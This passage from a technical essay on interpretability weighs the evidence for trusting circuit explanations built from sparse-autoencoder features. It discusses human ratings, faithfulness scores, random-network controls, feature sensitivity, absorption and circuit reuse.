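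The table also shows that the list of inputs is incomplete. If the connection strengths are 0.3 for "fire" and 0.5 for "boiling", with no bias, the formula predicts 3 for each figurative context and 1.5 each for "rage" and "furious". These predictions add up to 9 across the four angry contexts, which is 56% of the true total of 16. The formula also wrongly predicts 1.5 each for the burning barn and the boiling soup. A bias of −1.5 would correct those two errors, but it would also reduce the predictions for "rage" and "furious" to zero and the coverage to 19%.

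Changing the strengths can't fix this, because the two inputs have the same activations on "she was furious" as on "the soup was boiling", but the output is 4 in one case and zero in the other. No formula that uses only these inputs can predict both outputs, even if it multiplies the inputs instead of adding them. Something else must distinguish the contexts, perhaps a feature for being wronged or information that attention brings from "the lie". Real activations will rarely match so exactly, but a reader can look for contexts where the inputs are similar and the outputs are very different.

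A negative connection from a feature for physical heat might be part of the answer, since it could cancel the contributions in the literal contexts, much as the formula for "said" in *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs* subtracts cases that follow a quotation. But at the strengths above, "rage" and "furious" would still get only 1.5 each.

If the connection strengths come from a regression, they also depend on how often the sample uses a word figuratively. Suppose "fire" is the only input and the word appears in every context. The input is always 5, while the output is 4 when the word means anger and zero otherwise. The best-fitting strength is then 0.8 times the share of angry contexts. It is 0.4 if half of them are angry but only 0.08 if one in ten is, and an L1 penalty could then remove the connection. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*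 (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of regression to find one circuit for a whole task. If the task's examples used "fire" only for flames, the circuit would probably have no connection from "fire" to anger, even if the model uses one in other contexts.

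## How far a judgement of coherence can be trusted

In the invented anger example, the same "fire" input could pass or fail depending on which contexts the reader collected. Researchers have tested interpretations of real features by asking people to rate features, training dictionaries on untrained networks, writing new text that should activate a feature, and checking whether a circuit from one example reappears in the next. Most of these tests concern single features or whole tasks, so their results apply only indirectly to a list of inputs for one output feature.

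### Ratings by people

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the SAE features in Pythia-70M that affect a particular choice, such as "is" or "are" after "The teacher". They paired each sentence with a similar one that needs the other answer ("The teachers") and defined a feature's effect as

$$\text{effect} = m(\text{sentence, with } a \text{ set to } a') - m(\text{sentence})$$

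Here *m* measures how much more likely the model makes one verb than the other, *a* is the feature's activation on the first sentence, and *a′* is its activation on the second. Computing the effects exactly would require a separate run of the model for every feature, so they estimated them from gradients. The features with the largest effects form the circuit. Nobody examines the features until after this step, so whether a feature looks sensible can't affect its selection.

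People then rated some of these features from 0 to 100 for interpretability and wrote a description of each. For each feature, they saw the tokens on which it was most active, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed it, and a series of contexts. The table gives the mean ratings for random units and for the 30 units with the largest effects on each of two tasks. The tasks are verb agreement across a relative clause and guessing someone's profession from a biography.

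| | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The features that affect a task were easier to interpret than random ones, which is encouraging for circuit explanations. But a rater can find a feature clear, rate it highly and still describe it incorrectly. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. This mistake would be serious in an agreement circuit, where a plural-noun feature is an expected input but would look like an error if it were labelled "politics". The same habit may explain part of the gap between the two tasks, since gender and nursing are topics and grammatical number isn't.

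The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would disagree more. The raters also saw one feature at a time, so their scores don't measure whether the features in a circuit fit together.

The low ratings for neurons are weaker evidence than they look, because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single entry of a vector in the model, including the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues for using the MLP's hidden units instead. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which favours lining up meaningful quantities with individual hidden units during training, but not with individual entries of the MLP's output.

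On the same agreement sentences in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 hidden units reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and SAE features no longer gave smaller circuits. A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, so people would need to rate those 200 units too. Without that, the ratings above can't show whether SAE features are more interpretable than the neurons that work best in circuits.

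### A coherent story with low coverage

Marks and colleagues also examined one whole circuit, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the relative clause, and attention then carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where a last group of features promotes singular or plural verbs. This is a sensible way to solve the problem, and a reader would probably accept it.

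The circuit's *faithfulness* is only 0.21. To measure this, they set every feature outside the circuit to its average value and recorded how much of the preference for the right verb remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

The coherent explanation accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance on this task, measured against a baseline in which every feature is at its average. This share is low partly because the researchers set a high threshold to limit the number of features they had to annotate. Even so, the circuit had 86 nodes, including SAE errors. Larger circuits account for more of the performance but take more work to annotate.

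### Using readings to change a classifier

Another experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* tests whether readings of features are good enough to act on. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They found a circuit of 67 features, read all of them, and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession.

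They then tested it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected if gender had no influence. For comparison, they used labelled data to find the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to detecting gender. Removing those gave 88.5% and 54.3%, so the readings worked about as well as the labels.

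This is some of the best evidence that readings are useful, because wrong readings would have made the results worse. However, any two sets of 55 features from a circuit of 67 share at least 43, and two random sets share about 45 on average, so similar results are partly unavoidable. Removing a random 55 would have been a useful control. The task was also fairly easy, since deciding whether a feature is about gender or nursing is simpler than deciding whether it is a plausible input to another feature.

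### Readable features in random networks

Farnik's warning that SAEs on random networks can get high fuzzing scores comes from work she did with Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each:

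- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained token embeddings and the matrix that produces the output scores

As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe them and take the fuzzing test.

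In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions did worse than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models. So the scores seem to become less informative as models get larger.

A random network can have readable features because it still gives each token a consistent vector, and its random layers transform that vector in a consistent way. A feature can therefore respond to one token without the network having learned anything about it. Heap and colleagues show a feature in layer 12 of an untrained model that is active on the word "trainers", whether it means shoes or people.

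Descriptions of such features can sound much more sophisticated than the features are. In layer 20 of a fully randomised model, one feature's top contexts all contain the fragment "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The describing model labelled this feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only that label in a list of inputs might well accept the feature as part of an output feature about power or ownership.

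A measure of how many different tokens activate a feature does separate the two kinds of network. Heap and colleagues calculated

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token *t*'s share of the feature's total activation in its top contexts. This quantity, called entropy, is zero if one token has all the activation and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models it increased with depth. In the randomised versions it was generally lower and didn't increase in the same way, which suggests that their features mostly stay tied to one or a few tokens.

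Entropy was also high in the control, whose features respond to no token in particular, so high entropy alone is weak evidence of learned computation. Only trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. An input feature like this is better evidence than one that responds to a single word.

The result also affects how to interpret linked pairs. If a random network preserves token information from one layer to the next, an early feature for "papers" could easily have a strong connection to a later feature for "papers", and their meanings would match. This is a guess, because Heap and colleagues scored only single features, but four of the five pairs that Farnik and colleagues displayed had matching descriptions. Collecting the strongest pairs from a randomised copy of the model would show how strong the evidence from such a match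 is.

One reply is that trained and reset models can differ in their connections even when their features are equally readable. Farnik and colleagues found sparser derivatives in trained models than in copies with reset weights, though smaller MLP outputs might explain some of that difference. Even if smaller outputs explain none of it, the difference applies to a whole layer and doesn't show whether a particular input belongs in a list. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score isn't evidence that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs on trained models fail to find them.

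### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary rather than the language model. They trained three restricted versions of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B. In the first, the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the decoder vectors could move, but their cosine similarity with their starting values had to stay at 0.8 or more. In the third, the encoder vectors stayed random, so training could adjust only the threshold at which a feature became active and what the feature then added to the reconstruction.

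A language model described each of 200 features per SAE, using up to 15 of the feature's top-activating contexts. A second model used each description to sort 50 activating passages from 50 random ones. Average accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.88 for SAEs whose decoder vectors had to stay near their starting values. Other standard measures were also close. For instance, the restricted SAEs did as well as or slightly better than ordinary ones on a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others.

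The comparison with "random" features is less damaging than it looks. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting value. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the decoder could still learn a lot. More importantly, the encoder, which determines the contexts a reader sees, was unrestricted.

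The version with random encoder vectors is the best control for judging whether features are readable. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5, so training clearly makes features easier to describe. But 30% is still a lot for features with untrained directions, so one readable input feature shouldn't count for much.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true directions are known. They built each 100-entry vector by adding up about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in text, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. However, three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

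If language models are similar, a list could contain readable inputs that don't correspond to the model's own units, and it would be most likely to miss the rare units. The artificial data is only a rough guide. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, and the directions were independent of one another, unlike real features. The researchers didn't test transcoders, and they present the work as a criticism of current tests rather than of SAEs in general.

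### Favourable examples

Korznikov and colleagues illustrated their restricted SAEs with the highest-scoring features, including ones for measurements and quantities, future events and deadlines, and kindness and other good qualities in people. Any of these would look convincing in a paper about a new interpretability method.

With a random encoder, 30% of a dictionary of 73,728 features is about 22,000, so a researcher who wanted attractive examples would never run out. We therefore learn very little about a method from a few good examples unless we know how the researcher chose them. In the cases from earlier sections, Dunefsky and colleagues and Drori selected features without regard to what they meant, while Farnik and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Pearce and colleagues picked their examples by hand. Drori's selection method is probably part of the reason his features are among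 the hardest to explain.

Selection can also happen within a single list. Suppose that each input independently has a 30% chance of being readable by accident. If a reader has to explain the five strongest inputs, the chance that all five are readable is about 0.2%. If the reader can pick any five of the strongest 50, about 15 will be readable, so finding five is easy. Setting the cut-off before reading, and reporting every input above it, prevents the reader from picking only readable inputs or leaving out an odd one, such as "body parts" in the *not-good* circuit.

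### Contexts where a feature should be active

All of these ratings and scores depend on contexts where a feature is active, so they don't measure sensitivity, which was the weak point of the Arabic-script feature. Tian, Tian and Hu measured sensitivity for thousands of features in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of the new passages that activated it.

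The method leaves out the usual step of writing a description, because if a feature fails to respond to text based on a description, the description may be wrong. The new text instead comes directly from the examples. In early trials, adding a description made the new text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because descriptions were often too broad.

For an SAE on Gemma 2 2B with about a million features, most features did well. But of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) responded to at most a fifth. Such features are uncommon, but a reader could not identify them from their interpretability scores. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

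The new passages might not have resembled a feature's activating examples, so people compared the two without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 passages that had failed to activate their features as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated them. The researchers did some of the judging themselves, but the blinding should have prevented most bias.

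People can still overlook what a feature responds to. If they tend to notice topics and miss grammar, as the raters of circuit features did, two passages can look the same to them but differ in a way that affects whether the feature is active. In that case the feature is narrower than it looks rather than unreliable. Either way, a reader checking a circuit has a label that predicts activity in contexts where the feature is inactive.

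Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. If an output feature needs two inputs together and each has a sensitivity of 0.86, both will be active in only about 74% of the contexts where both meanings are present (again assuming independence), even if the list describes both meanings correctly.

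These figures may also be optimistic. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and features that often stopped responding when the examples were cut to about 20 tokens. In the largest SAEs, this removed 79% of the features, including many that depend on a longer context, for which a list of inputs would be most valuable.

### Feature absorption

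A known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. It occurs when one feature covers a special case of another. In Tian and colleagues' example, a feature for mathematics stays inactive on text about algebra because a feature for algebra is active instead. SAEs learn this because training rewards them for using fewer features.

Spelling provides a clear illustration. Suppose that a model represents "starts with E" by a direction **e** and the word "elephant" by a direction **f**, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. On the token "elephant", its activation vector is **e** + **f**. An SAE could represent this in two ways:

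| | Separate features | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector of "starts with E" | **e** | **e** |
| Decoder vector of "elephant" | **f** | (**e** + **f**)/√2 |
| Activation of "starts with E" on "elephant" | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of "elephant" on "elephant" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Total activation | 2 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the absorbed one uses one feature instead of two and has a lower total activation, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The "starts with E" feature still activates normally on other E words that have no feature of their own, so its top-activating contexts look correct.

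If an output feature for naming the first letter of a word has **e** as its encoder vector, then with separate features it receives a contribution of 1 from "starts with E" and nothing from "elephant". With absorption, "starts with E" contributes nothing on this token, and the whole contribution comes from "elephant", which has a connection strength of 0.71 and an activation of 1.41.

A reader who built a circuit from several other E words would list "starts with E" and leave out "elephant", which is the most important input on this token. If "elephant" did appear, the reader might reject the one input that explains the output, because an animal seems unrelated to naming a letter.

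Removing features one at a time could also mislead the reader. The model uses the same direction **e** for "elephant" as for other words that start with E, but the dictionary divides it differently. Removing "starts with E" would therefore change nothing on "elephant", which might wrongly suggest that the model spells this word in some other way. The search that would find the leaking tap in the wet-weather example works here too, and the connection strengths will identify the "elephant" feature even when its label gives no hint of its role.

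### The same circuit on another example

Even a correct list for one sentence may not apply to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, with five models of between two and four billion parameters. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task by taking the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. The task's circuit, *S*, consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. They then measured

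$$\text{reuse} = \text{average of } \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

where $C_i$ is the circuit for example *i*. If each example's circuit had 20 units and the task's circuit typically included only one of them, reuse would be 5%.

They used two methods of estimating effects, called EAP-IG and RelP, and two sizes of unit:

| Median reuse | Attention heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
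| EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |

Heads and whole MLPs recur from one example to the next, but they aren't specific to the task. Li and Subramani compared the accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit with the accuracy it lost when they removed another task's circuit. The average difference was only 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG and 5.4 for RelP. The circuits share many MLPs, which seem to be needed for almost every task.

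For neurons, by contrast, removing a task's own circuit did much more damage than removing another task's, even though few of the neurons recurred across examples. A unit that recurs isn't always important, either. The heads and MLPs in the logic task's circuits recurred often, but removing them did little more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type.

The two methods also disagreed. For heads and MLPs, the circuits they found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 0 means no shared units and 1 means identical circuits. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. So the circuits depended more on the method than on the task. A reader can make sense of whichever list they are given, but that doesn't tell them whether another method would have produced a quite different one.

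Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of dictionary features don't have both properties either. This is disappointing, because such features ought to be specific enough to describe a task and general enough to recur. But the measure may be too strict for them. It counts a unit as recurring only if exactly the same one appears again, so feature splitting lowers the result. In Drori's list of 169 inputs, a different feature for "of" might be active in each sentence, which would give low reuse even though the explanation stayed the same.

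Features in early layers add to this problem because they mostly respond to particular words. Marks and colleagues tested their agreement circuits on sentences containing words that weren't in the sentences they had used to find the circuits, so they measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards. Grouping features by meaning before comparing examples would help, but it would make the result depend on the labels again.

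Circuit size could also explain some of the low reuse for neurons. In these models, a circuit with 10% of the neurons contains at least 22,900, whereas about 200 were enough for verb agreement in Llama. Most of those 22,900 may have tiny effects and vary at random. In the smallest circuits, which used 1% of the neurons, neurons were still reused far less than heads and MLPs, but even those circuits contained about 2,300 neurons or more.

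The same measure would work for a single output feature. One could list the inputs that contribute most in each of many contexts where the feature is active, then count how many recur. Low reuse wouldn't necessarily mean that the lists are wrong, because CircuitLens finds groups of contexts, and each group may have its own set of inputs that recurs only within that group.

### Evidence on the three questions

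The studies bear very unevenly on the three questions involved in validating a circuit explanation:

| Evidence | Interpretable? | Meanings fit? | Account for the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people (Marks and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Removing gender features (Marks and colleagues) | Yes | Partly, for relevance to a task | No |
| Faithfulness of agreement circuits (Marks and colleagues; *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*) | No | No | Yes, for a task |
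| Random networks (Heap and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Dictionaries with random parts (Korznikov and colleagues) | Yes | No | Indirectly, through missing features |
| Sensitivity and absorption (Tian and colleagues) | Yes | No | Indirectly, through missed contexts |
| Reuse and specificity (Li and Subramani) | No | No | Partly, across examples of a task |

The middle column is almost empty, although readers of a circuit mainly judge the fit between meanings. A fairly simple way to test this judgement directly would be to show readers an output feature's description with either its real list of inputs or a list from another output feature of a similar kind, and ask which list they had been given. The blind studies by Dunefsky and colleagues come closest to this test, but they cover only nine features. If readers often accepted the wrong list, a good fit between meanings would be weak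 evidence for any circuit.
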